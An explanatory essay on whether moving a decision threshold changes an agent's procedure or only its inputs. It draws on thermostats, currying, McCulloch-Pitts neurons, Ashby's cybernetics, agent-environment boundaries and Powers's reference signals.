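# Does changing a decision threshold change an agent's decision procedure, or only its inputs?

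## The question, and the terms it needs

An on-off thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target that somebody has chosen, and runs a heater whenever the room is colder than the target. If the room is at 21 degrees Celsius and the target is 20, the heater is off. When somebody raises the target to 22, the heater comes on, although the room's temperature has not changed.

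This change can be described in two ways. On one description, the thermostat still follows the rule "heat whenever the room is below the target", and only the target has changed, to 22. On the other, it used to follow the rule "heat below 20" and now follows a different rule, "heat below 22". Both descriptions fit everything the heater does, but they disagree about whether its rule has changed. The same disagreement arises for anything that switches from one action to another at a cut-off, such as a bank clerk who refuses loans under a certain credit score, an animal that flees when a noise is loud enough, or a player in a game who cooperates once she trusts her partner enough. In each case, we can ask whether moving the cut-off gives the decision-maker a new input or replaces its decision procedure.

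In symbols, write $x$ for the measured temperature, 1 for heater on and 0 for heater off. The description with two rules uses two functions of one argument:

$$f_{20}(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x<20\\ 0 & \text{if } x\geq 20\end{cases}\qquad f_{22}(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x<22\\ 0 & \text{if } x\geq 22\end{cases}$$

Turning the dial swaps $f_{20}$ for $f_{22}$. These are different functions, since $f_{20}(21)=0$ and $f_{22}(21)=1$. The description with one rule uses a single function of two arguments, the temperature and the dial setting $s$:

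$$F(x,s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x<s\\ 0 & \text{if } x\geq s\end{cases}$$

Here $F(21,20)=0$ and $F(21,22)=1$, and $F$ itself is the same function before and after. Either notation produces this table:

| Room temperature | Dial at 20 | Dial at 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | on | on |
| 21 | off | on |
| 23 | off | off |

The dial makes a difference only from 20 degrees up to 22. Since $f_{20}(x)$ equals $F(x,20)$, the table alone gives no reason to prefer one notation to the other.

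Engineers write a decision threshold both as a variable input and as a fixed parameter, sometimes on the same page. *Relay Control*, a set of course notes on switching a laboratory heater, gives a formula for the heater's power in which the set-point, or target temperature, has a time index like the measured temperature's, so the target can change from one moment to the next. The program below the formula lists the target under "control parameters", beside the heater's minimum and maximum power, and keeps it at 40 for the whole run. One exercise then has students raise it to 50 after 300 seconds.

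The thermostat in this example is simpler than most real ones. A heater that switches at exactly 20 degrees tends to chatter, turning on and off repeatedly as sensor noise moves the reading above and below 20. Real thermostats therefore have a deadzone. The heater turns on slightly below the target, turns off slightly above it, and stays as it was in between. *Relay Control* gives a typical deadzone of 0.5 to 1 degree Fahrenheit for home heating. Such a thermostat has two switching temperatures, but turning the dial moves both, so it raises the same question and the simpler version is enough here.

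### The terms

The *threshold* is the value at which a rule switches from one action to another. The *set-point* is the target value that a regulating system compares with its measurement. In an on-off thermostat the set-point serves as the threshold, which is why people talk of raising either. Other devices can have one without the other. A car's cruise control has a set speed but adjusts the throttle gradually, and a smoke alarm has a threshold but no target level of smoke.

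An *input* is a quantity the rule reads when it selects an action. A *parameter* is a quantity that stays fixed while the rule is in use and determines which rule it is. $f_{20}$ is a *one-argument rule* because temperature is its only input, and its threshold, 20, is a parameter. $F$ is a *two-argument rule* because the temperature and the set-point are both inputs.

The Modelica Standard Library, a collection of ready-made components for simulating physical systems, includes both. Modelica Association's *LessThreshold* has one input signal and a threshold parameter. The Less block, described in OpenModelica's *Modelica.Blocks.Logical.Less* (2024), compares two input signals and has no threshold parameter. Modelica Association's *OnOffController*, the block closest to a household thermostat, takes the reference value as an input signal and the width of the band around it as a parameter.

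The official vocabulary of control engineering leans towards calling the set-point an input. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a *reference variable* (2013) as an "input variable to a comparing element" that sets the desired value. A *comparing element* (2013) takes two inputs and outputs the difference between them. Further upstream, a *command variable* (2013) is a quantity that enters the system from outside and that the control does not influence. An engineer can use these definitions to label a diagram, but they leave open whether changing the set-point changes the procedure.

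Ashby (1956) uses "input" in an older sense that conflicts with the definitions above. *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, his founding textbook on control in machines and organisms, considers a machine with a three-position switch. Each position gives the machine a different *transformation*, a table of which state follows which, and so a different way of behaving. In his arithmetical version, $n' = n + a$, the machine changes $n$ at every step, and $a$ determines whether it adds 1, 2 or 3. Ashby calls $a$ a parameter and adds that the parameter, "as something that can vary, is its input". In his vocabulary, then, turning the dial changes both the machine's input and its way of behaving, so the two descriptions of the thermostat are compatible.

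Ashby does insist on separating a change of state from a change of transformation. A thermostat and its room can be treated as one machine with a dial. If the room cools from 21 to 19 with the dial at 20, the heater turns on, which is a change of state produced by the machine's own workings. Turning the dial is a change of transformation, and it comes from an experimenter or some other outside factor. The distinction is real and useful, but it depends on where the outside begins. A later definition of Ashby's, from a 1961 handout reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Machine with Input*, describes the input as the part of the machine's state "regarded as under exterior control", so someone has to decide which part that is.

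*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper on how to find the agents in a causal model, uses *decision rule* for a mapping from the information available at a decision to the action taken. An agent's *policy* is the collection of all its decision rules. A thermostat has only one decision to make, so its policy is a single decision rule, and in this report policy means the mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. An agent's *decision procedure* is whatever stays the same when its inputs change, and people who disagree about the thermostat disagree about what that is.

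The smallest example in Kenton and colleagues shows a problem with identifying the procedure with the policy. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time it slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and going left with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right. An experimenter then changes the odds, so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, and lets the mouse find this out. The two probabilities swap, and the mouse goes left. In the paper's terms, the mouse's decision rule has changed from "go right" to "go left". But, as with the thermostat, one could just as well say that the mouse is doing what it did before, heading for wherever the cheese is likelier to be, with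 new information.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about a changed decision threshold are often arguing about different things. They may be asking whether the behaviour changed, whether the procedure changed, or whether the system is an agent.

Behaviour is the easiest to settle, because we can observe it, but it is a poor guide to the procedure. If the room cools from 21 to 19 degrees while the dial stays at 20, the heater comes on, but nobody would say the thermostat had acquired a new procedure. And if the room stays at 19 all evening, turning the dial from 20 to 22 changes something in the thermostat without changing when the heater runs.

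Behaviour can also seem to contradict itself, which makes the question about the procedure pressing. In Ashby's example, an experimenter pulls a 40-centimetre pendulum to 30 degrees, releases it, and records its angle every quarter of a second. One reading is 10 degrees, and the next is 24 degrees on the other side. To check, the experimenter releases the pendulum from rest at 10 degrees, and a quarter of a second later it is at 3 degrees. The same angle has had two different successors. Ashby defines a "system" as a list of variables that the investigator chooses from the physical object's endless properties. His remedy is to add angular velocity to a list that had only angle, so that each state has one successor.

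An observer who cannot see the thermostat's dial is in the same position. The room is at 21 on both Monday and Tuesday, but the heater is off on Monday and running on Tuesday. The observer may add the dial to the list of variables and keep a single rule, or keep the short list and conclude that somebody altered the machine overnight, much as a child, in another of Ashby's examples, takes a toy apart and builds a different one from the pieces. Either explanation fits both days, so to choose between them the observer has to say what the procedure is, which cannot be settled from the two observations alone.

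Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. If somebody rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would not adapt and would keep the unit running as the room got colder. The thermostat by itself is therefore not an agent on this definition, but the thermostat together with its designers is, since designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent always depends on prior choices, including where the observer draws the system's boundary and what counts as adaptation. For example, if a policy gives different outputs for different inputs, an observer who counts any change of output as adaptation will see it as adaptive, while one who notices that the same input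 always gets the same output will see a fixed function.

Knowing whether something is an agent doesn't settle whether its decision procedure has changed. Someone can be sure that a thermostat is not an agent and still not know whether turning its dial from 20 to 22 replaced its procedure. The same difficulty arises with a human being, since being sure that she is an agent doesn't settle whether she has changed her way of deciding or only her standards.

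### What depends on the answer

In practice, the question matters most for prediction. Someone with good reason to think the thermostat follows $F$ can predict what it will do at an untried setting. For example, if the room is at 26 degrees and the dial is at 28, the heater will be on. Someone who has only watched it at settings of 20 and 22 knows two one-argument rules and has no grounds for inferring a third. The device might contain a safety limiter that treats every setting above 25 as 25, in which case the heater would stay off.

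How the mouse responds to a change in the world depends on when the change happens. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent selects its policy, to which it may adapt, from later ones, to which it cannot. If the experimenter changes the odds on the cheese after the mouse has settled on "go right", the mouse still goes right, and its chance of getting the cheese drops to 0.30. To predict this correctly, we have to know whether the mouse consults the cheese's location on each trial or used it earlier to form its rule.

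The question also matters for deciding whether two agents reason alike. Two thermostats, one set to 20 and the other to 22, are either two copies of one device at different settings or two devices with different rules. The distinction is unimportant for thermostats, but it may matter in a game. A player who believes that her counterpart reasons exactly as she does has some reason to expect the counterpart to reach the same conclusion. If the counterpart needs more confidence than she does before cooperating, whether that expectation is still sound depends at least partly on whether the threshold is part of the reasoning or one of its inputs.

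The question also bears on whose decision an action was. Suppose a bank clerk turns away an applicant with a credit score of 620 whom she would have accepted last week. If the bank has raised its minimum from 600 to 650 and she looks the minimum up each time, it seems natural to say that she decided as she always does and that the bank's managers made the difference. If the managers changed nothing and she has grown stricter, the refusal seems more fully her own, though the applicant sees the same thing in both cases.

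When judging a particular system, it helps to follow a fixed order. An investigator first writes down the rule and notes whether the threshold appears in it as a constant or as an input. Because the same rule can be written either way, the next step is to find out what actually sets the threshold, which might be a person adjusting a dial, a designer, or the system's own beliefs and goals. The investigator then chooses a standard for "the same procedure", which could require only equal outputs or could also require the steps in between to match. That standard determines what to test for, either by intervening on the system or, where nobody can intervene, by examining the record of what it did. Comparisons between players and attributions of agency or responsibility come last, since a mistake at any earlier step carries over into them.

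## Writing the threshold as a fixed constant or as an input

The rules $f_{20}$ and $f_{22}$ give the same heater states as $F$ at the corresponding thresholds. More generally, we can turn any rule that takes its threshold as an input into a family of rules with fixed thresholds, and turn the family back into a single rule, without changing any output. The same is true of programs. So the way a rule is written is weaker evidence about the system than it seems.

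### Currying and the s-m-n theorem

*Currying* turns a function of two arguments into a function of one argument whose output is itself a function. The name honours the logician Haskell Curry, although Moses Schönfinkel had the idea six years before him and Gottlob Frege had used it in 1893. Currying $F$ gives a function $\hat F$ that takes only the dial setting and returns a one-argument rule:

$$\hat F(s)=f_s,\qquad\text{where } f_s(x)=F(x,s)$$

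The rule $\hat F(20)$ is "heat below 20", and $\hat F(22)$ is "heat below 22". To recover the function that takes both setting and temperature as inputs, we look up the setting's rule and apply it to the temperature.

Converting between the two forms loses nothing in either direction. Suppose there are only three room temperatures and two dial settings. A two-argument rule assigns "on" or "off" to each of the six combinations, so there are $2^6=64$ such rules. A one-argument rule assigns "on" or "off" to each of the three temperatures, so there are $2^3=8$ such rules, and $8^2=64$ ways to choose one for each setting. Every two-argument rule matches exactly one of these choices.

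Some programming languages, including Haskell and ML, give every function one argument. A programmer who wants a two-argument thermostat in Haskell typically writes a function that takes the setting and returns a rule. Her thermostat is the same whether we count one argument or two, because the count reflects only how Haskell defines functions.

$F$ is equivalent to the whole family, though, and one member of the family does not determine the rest. At a setting of 20, $F$ gives the rule "heat below 20". A device with its dial wired backwards, so that it heats below $40-s$ at setting $s$, would follow the same rule at that setting, and so would a device with a dummy dial connected to nothing. At a setting of 22, the three devices heat below 22, 18 and 20 respectively. Someone who has only the one-argument rule can always write a two-argument rule that contains it, but has to choose among several.

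One might suspect that programs are harder to convert than functions, because a function is only a table of answers while a program is a recipe for working them out. The s-m-n theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, removes that worry. Number all the programs in some language, and write $\varphi_p$ for the function that program number $p$ computes. With the dial setting written first, the theorem guarantees a single computable function, here called $\mathrm{sub}$, such that for every program $p$, setting $s$ and temperature $x$

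$$\varphi_{\mathrm{sub}(p,s)}(x)=\varphi_p(s,x)$$

Give $\mathrm{sub}$ the code of the two-argument thermostat and the number 20, and its output is the code of a thermostat with 20 built in. No ingenuity is needed, and the same function does the job for every program in the language. (The letters in the theorem's name come from Kleene's symbol for $\mathrm{sub}$, an S that carries the number of arguments fixed and the number left free.)

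A common illustration of the conversion takes a program that adds two numbers and fixes one of them at 3. The result is a short wrapper that takes one number and passes it, along with 3, to the original program, which is unchanged. A thermostat with 20 built in might contain only a comparison with 20, or it might contain the entire two-argument program and a line that supplies 20 to it. Both compute $f_{20}$. An engineer who opened the second would find a comparison between two variables, and would probably say that the device reads its threshold.

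### A neuron with a movable threshold

The thermostat's two descriptions, "heat below 20" and "heat below 22", differ only in a number. With other threshold devices, changing the number seems to change the kind of rule. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) described a model neuron that fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active together. Suppose such a neuron has two inputs, $A$ and $B$, each 0 or 1, and fires when their sum reaches a threshold $\theta$. With $\theta=2$ it fires only if both inputs are on, which is logical AND. With $\theta=1$ it fires if at least one is on, which is OR. *Building Logic from Neurons*, a chapter on assembling circuits from such units, gives these standard textbook values. McCulloch and Pitts required the sum to exceed the threshold instead of reaching it, but with whole-number inputs this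 only shifts the threshold by one.

AND and OR have different names, different symbols and different places in logic. If a neuron's threshold falls from 2 to 1, it seems natural to say that the neuron now computes something else. But suppose we give it a third input, $C$, and leave the threshold at 2. It now fires when at least two of its three inputs are on, which makes it a *majority gate*. The truth table in *3-Input Majority Function*, a teaching page on logic design, lists its eight cases, and sorting them by the value of $C$ gives this:

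| $A$ | $B$ | Two inputs, threshold 2 (AND) | Majority gate, $C=0$ | Two inputs, threshold 1 (OR) | Majority gate, $C=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The columns match because $A+B+C\geq 2$ is the same condition as $A+B\geq 2-C$. Switching $C$ on does to the other two inputs exactly what lowering the threshold by one would do. So we can say that the neuron has gone from AND to OR, or that it is still taking a majority vote and one voter has changed its vote. (This has nothing to do with gates that count as AND or OR according to how somebody reads their voltages, since here the signal on $C$ really is different.)

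Engineers make an OR gate out of a three-input majority gate by fixing one input at 1. The diagram still shows three inputs, but the fixed one never varies while the gate is in use, so it functions as a parameter.

The *bias* of a perceptron, an early kind of trainable neural network, comes from the same rearrangement. Bullinaria (2015), in *Neural Computation*, a set of lecture notes, writes a neuron's output as a step function of its summed input minus its threshold. Write $x_i$ for the signals and $w_i$ for the weights on them. The subtracted threshold can then pass for one more weighted signal:

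$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i-\theta \;=\; \sum_{i=0}^{n} w_i x_i,\qquad\text{with } w_0=-\theta \text{ and } x_0=1$$

The bias is $w_0$, the weight on an imaginary input that is always 1, so a training method can adjust the threshold along with the other weights. Training turns AND into OR by changing $w_0$ from $-2$ to $-1$ while that input stays at 1. In the majority gate, the weight on $C$ stays at 1 and the input $C$ changes instead. Only the product of weight and input enters the sum, so the neuron's output doesn't show which of the two changed.

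McCulloch and Pitts needed this kind of substitution because thresholds in real nervous systems change, while their logical calculus assumed that the number of active inputs needed for firing is fixed. A neuron that has just fired may be harder to excite for a while, which they called extinction, and learning can make a neuron permanently easier to excite. They proved that any net with changing thresholds has a counterpart with fixed thresholds that gives the same results, although perhaps not at the same time.

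Their construction for extinction can be illustrated by a neuron with two inputs that are both permanently on and a threshold of 2 that rises to 3 for one step after each firing. The neuron fires, misses a step because two inputs cannot reach 3, fires again, and so on. It fires in the same pattern if its threshold stays at 2 and a loop from its output back to itself delivers an inhibitory signal one step after each firing. If the threshold would have stayed high for longer, longer loops can deliver further inhibitory signals at the right delays. The loops replace a change in the neuron's rule with an input from its own earlier firing.

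McCulloch and Pitts did not take their proof to show that extinction works through loops. They called the substitute nets "fictitious" and wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They attributed extinction to a continuous change in threshold, which depends on electrical and chemical variables such as the concentration of ions. They also held that behaviour is never enough to identify a single net, although only one of the imaginable nets exists. The same view seems right for thermostats, since two descriptions of a thermostat can agree on every output while only one is true of its wiring.

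A threshold can also move without changing any rule. McCulloch and Pitts noted that a shift in threshold matters only to the nearest whole number. A two-input neuron whose threshold drifts from 1.2 to 1.8 computes AND throughout, because the sum of its inputs is never between those values. Anyone who identifies the procedure with the one-argument rule should say that this neuron has kept its procedure.

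### A higher set-point and a sensor that reads low

So far the threshold has turned into an additional input. It can also trade places with an input that was there all along. Suppose that nobody touches the dial, which stays at 20, but the thermostat's sensor develops a fault and reads 2 degrees low. The heater then behaves as if somebody had raised the set-point to 22:

$$F(x,\,s+2)=F(x-2,\,s)\qquad\text{because}\qquad x<s+2 \iff x-2<s$$

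When the room is at 21, the thermostat with the higher set-point compares 21 with 22, and the one with the faulty sensor compares 19 with 20. Both run the heater. Only the difference between reading and set-point affects the result, so the two thermostats do the same thing at every temperature, and both rooms settle around 22. You could not tell them apart from a complete log of the heater and the true room temperature. The problem also has a statistical version for noisy choices.

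The two cases come apart as soon as something else uses the sensor. Suppose that it also feeds a display on the wall and a frost alarm that sounds at readings below 5 degrees:

| | Set-point raised to 22, sensor accurate | Set-point at 20, sensor 2 degrees low |
|---|---|---|
| Heater, room at 21 | on | on |
| Display, room at 21 | 21 | 19 |
| Heater, room at 6 | on | on |
| Frost alarm, room at 6 | silent | sounding |

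The set-point affects only the heater, whereas the sensor affects all three devices. An investigator can therefore tell which has changed by checking whether the other two devices are also affected. This test depends on how the parts are connected, which the heater's formula doesn't include.

The test can miss a fault in the wire from the sensor to the thermostat. If the fault is beyond the point where the display and the alarm branch off, both still work correctly and only the heater is affected. An accurate display shows that the sensor is working, but not that the thermostat is receiving an accurate reading. Somebody has to measure the signal at the thermostat to establish that, or at least check whether the dial has moved.

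The equivalence also requires that the rule use only the difference between the reading and the set-point. The thermostat with the safety limiter, which caps its setting at 25, doesn't meet this condition. If its dial is at 24, raising it to 26 makes the thermostat heat below 25, because of the cap. Leaving the dial at 24 but using a sensor that reads 2 degrees low makes it heat below 26. At 25.5 degrees, the heater is off in the first case and on in the second. The equivalence also fails if a sensor reads 10 per cent low instead of a fixed amount low. This effectively raises a set-point of 20 by about 2.2 degrees but a set-point of 10 by only 1.1, so no fixed change to the dial matches it at every setting.

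### Ashby's machine with input

Ashby's description of a machine with a switch in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* is a form of currying. The machine has four states, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and from state $a$ it moves to $c$, $b$ or $d$ when the switch is at 1, 2 or 3 respectively. Ashby represents the machine by a set of transformations, one for each switch position, just as $\hat F$ represents the thermostat by a list of one-argument rules.

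Moving the switch changes the transformation in force but not the machine, as his discussion of joining machines together makes clear. He wants a way of joining machines that leaves each "the same machine that it was before", which excludes two cars that lock together in a crash. His condition is that each machine should affect the other only through its input. A clock that turns the thermostat's dial down at night meets this condition, so the thermostat is the same machine at midnight as at noon, although it is following a different transformation. Someone who asks whether its decision procedure has changed could be asking about the machine or the transformation.

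Ashby also offers a test for telling a parameter from a quantity that the machine transforms. Write equations for the next value of each quantity, marked with a prime. Whatever appears on the right of the equations but never on the left is a parameter. For the thermostat alone, with $h$ for the state of the heater, there is one equation:

$$h'=F(x,s)$$

Both $x$ and $s$ appear only on the right, so the room temperature is as much a parameter as the dial setting. If we treat the thermostat and the room as one machine, the next room temperature depends on the present one, on the heater and on the outdoor temperature $w$, through some function $G$:

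$$x'=G(x,h,w),\qquad h'=F(x,s)$$

Now $x$ appears on the left, while the set-point and the weather remain parameters. If we also include the clock that turns the dial, we add an equation for $s'$. The set-point is then part of the machine's state, and the same transformation describes the whole system both day and night.

So under this test, the set-point may have the same status as room temperature, have a different status, or not be a parameter at all, depending on how many quantities we list. Ashby's 1961 definition of a machine with input, as reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web, requires only that input and internal state together determine the next internal state, so it doesn't narrow this down. Ashby counts as a living organism's parameters all the variables whose change directly affects it, including the conditions in which it lives. If each combination of parameter values selects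 a way of behaving, then even a change in the wind gives an animal a new way of behaving.

Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, used the freedom to enlarge the list to argue that a machine cannot change its own organization, by which he meant the rule that takes its present state to its next one. The notes on his work in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* set out the argument. If the rule seems to change when the machine reaches a certain state, then the rule depends on the state and we had misdescribed it, because a rule that includes that dependence never changes. Otherwise the rule depends on something external, and the machine has not changed itself.

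Ashby's homeostat, a machine meant to model adaptation, has a few essential variables that have to stay within limits. When one goes outside them, a higher level of the machine resets the lower level's connections at random and keeps whichever ones bring the variables back. An observer who watches only the lower level sees one rule replaced by another, while someone who also watches the higher level sees a single, unchanging arrangement for resetting connections. Ashby establishes that the second description is always available. I don't think this shows that the first is mistaken, because the lower level's connections really have changed.

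### Two extremes

If enlarging the rule always makes a change of procedure disappear, it is worth seeing where that leads. A *universal interpreter* is a program that takes another program as input and runs it. It is a theorem of computability theory that such interpreters exist, and an ordinary computer is a practical approximation to one. In symbols, an interpreter $U$ satisfies

$$U(p,x)=\varphi_p(x)$$

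for every program $p$ and every input $x$. Put one inside a thermostat. At first $p$ is a program for heating below 20, then one for heating below 22, then one for heating only above 22, and finally one that ignores the temperature and plays chess. On the description that counts $p$ as an input, the thermostat has followed the same procedure throughout. Replacing the interpreter itself makes no difference, because a second interpreter can take the first one's code as input. If every quantity that can count as an input has to count as one, no change to any program ever alters a procedure.

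We can also go to the opposite extreme. The rule $f_{20}$ has the set-point built in but still takes the temperature as an input. If we build in the temperature too, the rule has no inputs. For a room at 21 with the dial at 20, its output is "off". If the room cools to 20.9, the built-in temperature is different, so the thermostat has a new procedure every time the temperature changes. If we instead count all rules with the same output as the same rule, there are only two procedures, "on" and "off", and a change of procedure is just a change of behaviour.

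A decision procedure is supposed to stay the same through some changes and not others, which makes it useful for predicting what a system will do next. Both extremes fail at this, though neither contains a mathematical error. If we know only that a device contains an interpreter, we can't predict tonight's heating until we know the program. Nor can we predict what the heater will do at 19 degrees from a procedure that has everything built in, including the 21 degrees at which the heater was off.

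Counting the shortest adequate description as the procedure does not by itself settle whether the threshold is a constant or an input, because which description is shortest depends on which settings it has to cover. For a dial with twenty settings, $F$ is shorter than a list of twenty separate rules. But for a thermostat glued at 20 in the factory, $f_{20}$ is shorter than $F$ with a note that the setting is always 20. To know which settings the description has to cover, we need to know how the device is built and used.

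### What the written form can settle

The written form can rule out some explanations of a change in behavior. A neuron that adds two binary inputs and compares the sum with a threshold can compute only four functions, whatever its threshold. It always fires if the threshold is 0 or below, computes OR at 1 and AND at 2, and never fires above 2. It cannot compute XOR, in which exactly one input must be on, because it would have to fire at a sum of 1 but not at a sum of 2. If such a neuron goes from AND to XOR, something other than its threshold has changed. Similarly, no setting of $F$ makes a thermostat heat a room only when the room is warmer than 22, so turning the dial cannot explain why a thermostat starts doing so.

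These conclusions hold only relative to the family of rules written down, and it is easy to write a larger family. For example, many household thermostats have a switch for heating or cooling. If the rule takes the switch position as a third input, running the equipment only above 22 is ordinary behaviour when the switch is set to cooling. This is a good description of a thermostat that has the switch. The same three-input rule can also fit every observation of a thermostat that was wired backwards, but the third input would then correspond to nothing that the device reads.

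## Finding out what sets the threshold

To find out whether a thermostat reads its threshold as an input or has a threshold of 20 built in, an investigator has to trace the number to its source, which might be someone turning a dial, a factory setting or a fuel bill. Her answer also depends on how much of what she finds she counts as part of the system.

### Four boundaries around one thermostat

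Suppose a homeowner feels cold and turns the thermostat dial from 20 to 22. An observer can draw the *boundary* between the system and its surroundings tightly around the sensor and the relay (the switch that operates the heater), or more widely.

| Inside the boundary | The set-point is | What happened that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Relay and sensor | an input, which comes from the dial | The same rule received a new input |
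| Relay, sensor and dial | a stored parameter, which stays put until somebody outside resets it | Somebody outside replaced "heat below 20" with "heat below 22" |
| Relay, sensor, dial and owner | an output of the owner, which the relay receives | The owner responded to a draught as she always does |
| Relay, sensor, dial, owner and designer | an output of the owner, within a range that the designer chose | The same as in the row above, but the relay's comparison is now an output too, since the designer produced it |

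All four rows describe the same evening, but only the second contains a change of rule, so widening the system's boundary can make such a change appear or disappear. Adding the dial makes one appear because a number that used to come from outside is now part of the system. Adding the owner makes it disappear again.

The answer in the third row depends on why she turned the dial. If there was no draught and she decided to live in a warmer house from now on, we have to ask whether *her* way of deciding has changed. Putting the source of the threshold inside the boundary means we have to examine that source, which may be harder than examining a dial.

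The designer matters most when the thermostat has no dial. If the factory fixes the set-point at 20, that number is the output of the designer's judgement about comfort and fuel, which the device may not contain. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on designing agents for a given machine, treats the utility function, which scores how well things turn out, as external to the agent. The function defines the problem the designer has to solve, and the agent need not represent it. If fuel becomes expensive, the designer may conclude that next year's model should heat below 18. The new model would then follow a different rule, even though the designer applied the same standard to the new fuel price.

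Which boundary to use depends on what we want to know. An electrician who suspects a faulty relay should put the dial outside the boundary. A gas supplier forecasting demand for a cold week should include the owners, because they will be turning their dials. Either boundary works if we keep it fixed, but if we count the dial as part of the thermostat at one point and part of the room at another, we can get whatever answer we like.

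### What depends on the boundary

Reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, has a precise version of this problem. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) describes a program that learns to play a video game from the picture on the screen. Programmers commonly shrink the picture first, and we can count the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player. For many learning algorithms, this choice doesn't affect what the program does. But it changes what the states are, and so it changes $Q^*$, the total reward a player can expect from taking a certain action in a certain state and playing as well as possible afterwards.

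Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B. The only available action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and the program can only predict 0.5 for both. If A and B count as separate states, the correct values are 1 and 0, so the prediction is always wrong by 0.5. If we move the boundary so that the program receives A and B as a single state, the correct value is their average, 0.5, and the prediction is exactly right. A standard performance theorem then guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 with the merged state but only −0.5 with separate states, which is useless because no reward is below 0. The program's actual average reward is 0.5 in either case.

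Even the best policy can change with the boundary. Suppose a game ends in a random draw, and a player's earlier moves affect the odds. If she cannot see the result of the draw, she should choose moves that improve her odds. Jiang redescribes the draw as sending her to one of two final positions, each with its own winning move. If she can tell the positions apart, she wins every time, so her earlier moves no longer matter. Someone who copied her would then learn nothing about improving the odds.

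The average reward of a fixed policy from the game's usual starting point doesn't depend on the boundary. We can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the results, without deciding where the player ends and the game begins. Similarly, a house's gas meter gives the same reading whether or not the dial is part of the thermostat. Whether the thermostat changed its procedure is more like $Q^*$, which does depend on the boundary. Jiang doesn't discuss changes of procedure, but the comparison suggests that two people who disagree about one should first check that they have drawn the same boundary. (Abel and colleagues make a similar claim about agency.) Jiang doesn't want to abandon concepts that depend on the boundary, because they are often easier to work with mathematically.

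### Reference signals and nested control

By convention, control engineers treat the set-point, or *reference signal*, as an input and the *gains*, the numbers that determine how strongly the controller reacts to a given error, as parameters. A very simple cruise control might open the throttle by an extra $u$ per cent according to

$$u=K(r-v)$$

where $r$ is the set speed, $v$ is the measured speed and $K$ is the gain. With $K=2$, a set speed of 100 km/h and a measured speed of 95, the throttle opens by an extra 10 per cent. The driver can double that by raising the set speed to 105, and a mechanic can double it by raising the gain to 4. At 95 km/h we couldn't tell which of them had intervened. At 100 km/h, the extra throttle is 10 per cent after the driver's change and zero after the mechanic's.

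Under the engineers' convention, the driver has given the same controller a new input, while the mechanic has changed the controller. The convention suits machines whose user changes the reference during a trip but not the gain. It is less clear how to apply it to a system without a user.

William Powers, who applied control theory to the behaviour of living things, argued in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) that a diagram in Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) had misled psychologists on this point. In the diagram, an arrow labelled "input" runs into the element that compares two signals. The arrow is the reference signal, but psychologists took it to be a stimulus. Information from the senses enters at another point. Engineers draw the reference as an input because people operate artificial control systems by setting it. In an organism, Powers argues, internal processes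 set it and nobody outside has access to it. He adds that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose".

Powers's example is a laboratory task in which a person uses a control to keep a cursor beside a mark on a screen while something else pushes it away. Engineering psychologists called the gap between cursor and mark the "error". Powers objects that the gap is only something the person sees, and she could hold it at any size she wanted. A helmsman might keep the compass reading a few degrees east of the intended course because he remembers that magnetic north is off to the west. If the person in the laboratory prefers a gap of two centimetres, the experimenter cannot change that preference directly and has to stop the experiment and persuade her to aim for zero. The experimenter's instructions are an input to her, and her new target results from whatever she does with them.

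The target is therefore an input to the part of her that compares it with the screen, but it is internal to her as a whole. Powers represents the target as a signal when he diagrams the inside of a control system, and as an adjustable constant in the function from sensory input to behavior when he treats the organism as a black box.

Powers proposed that a higher control system inside the organism sets the reference. According to an online summary of his book *Behavior*, the higher system never drives the muscles directly, because two systems connected to the same output would counteract each other and reach a standstill. It can act only by setting the reference of the system below, so its output is the lower system's goal.

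The owner of the house stands in this relation to her thermostat. Suppose that she wants the room to *feel* like 20 degrees and that a draught makes it feel $c$ degrees colder than the thermometer reads. She sets the dial to

$$s=20+c$$

which is 20 on a still evening and 22 when $c=2$. The thermostat's threshold has moved, but the owner's rule and her own target of 20 have not. Perhaps that target moves as well, when the heating bill arrives. In that case something further up is weighing warmth against money, and we can ask the same question there. We have to stop somewhere, and a sensible place is the first number that nothing changes during the period we care about.

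### A threshold computed from costs

Some thresholds have no dial and come out of a calculation. Suppose that a fruit grower hears a probability of frost, $p$, every evening. Protecting her orchard for the night costs $C$. An unprotected orchard loses fruit worth $L$ if there is a frost, and a protected one loses nothing. Protection costs her $C$ for certain, while leaving the trees alone costs her $pL$ on average, so she does better to protect them when

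$$C<pL,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose that $L$ is 100, the forecast is 0.3 and the price of fuel doubles:

| Cost of protection | Threshold $C/L$ | Expected loss without protection | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 30 | protect |
| 40 | 0.4 | 30 | don't protect |

The grower does opposite things on two evenings with the same forecast. Someone who knows only the forecasts and the decisions will say that her rule changed from "protect above 0.2" to "protect above 0.4", but someone who also knows the cost can say that she followed "protect above $C/L$" on both evenings. If her utility is simply money, she also maximised expected utility both times.

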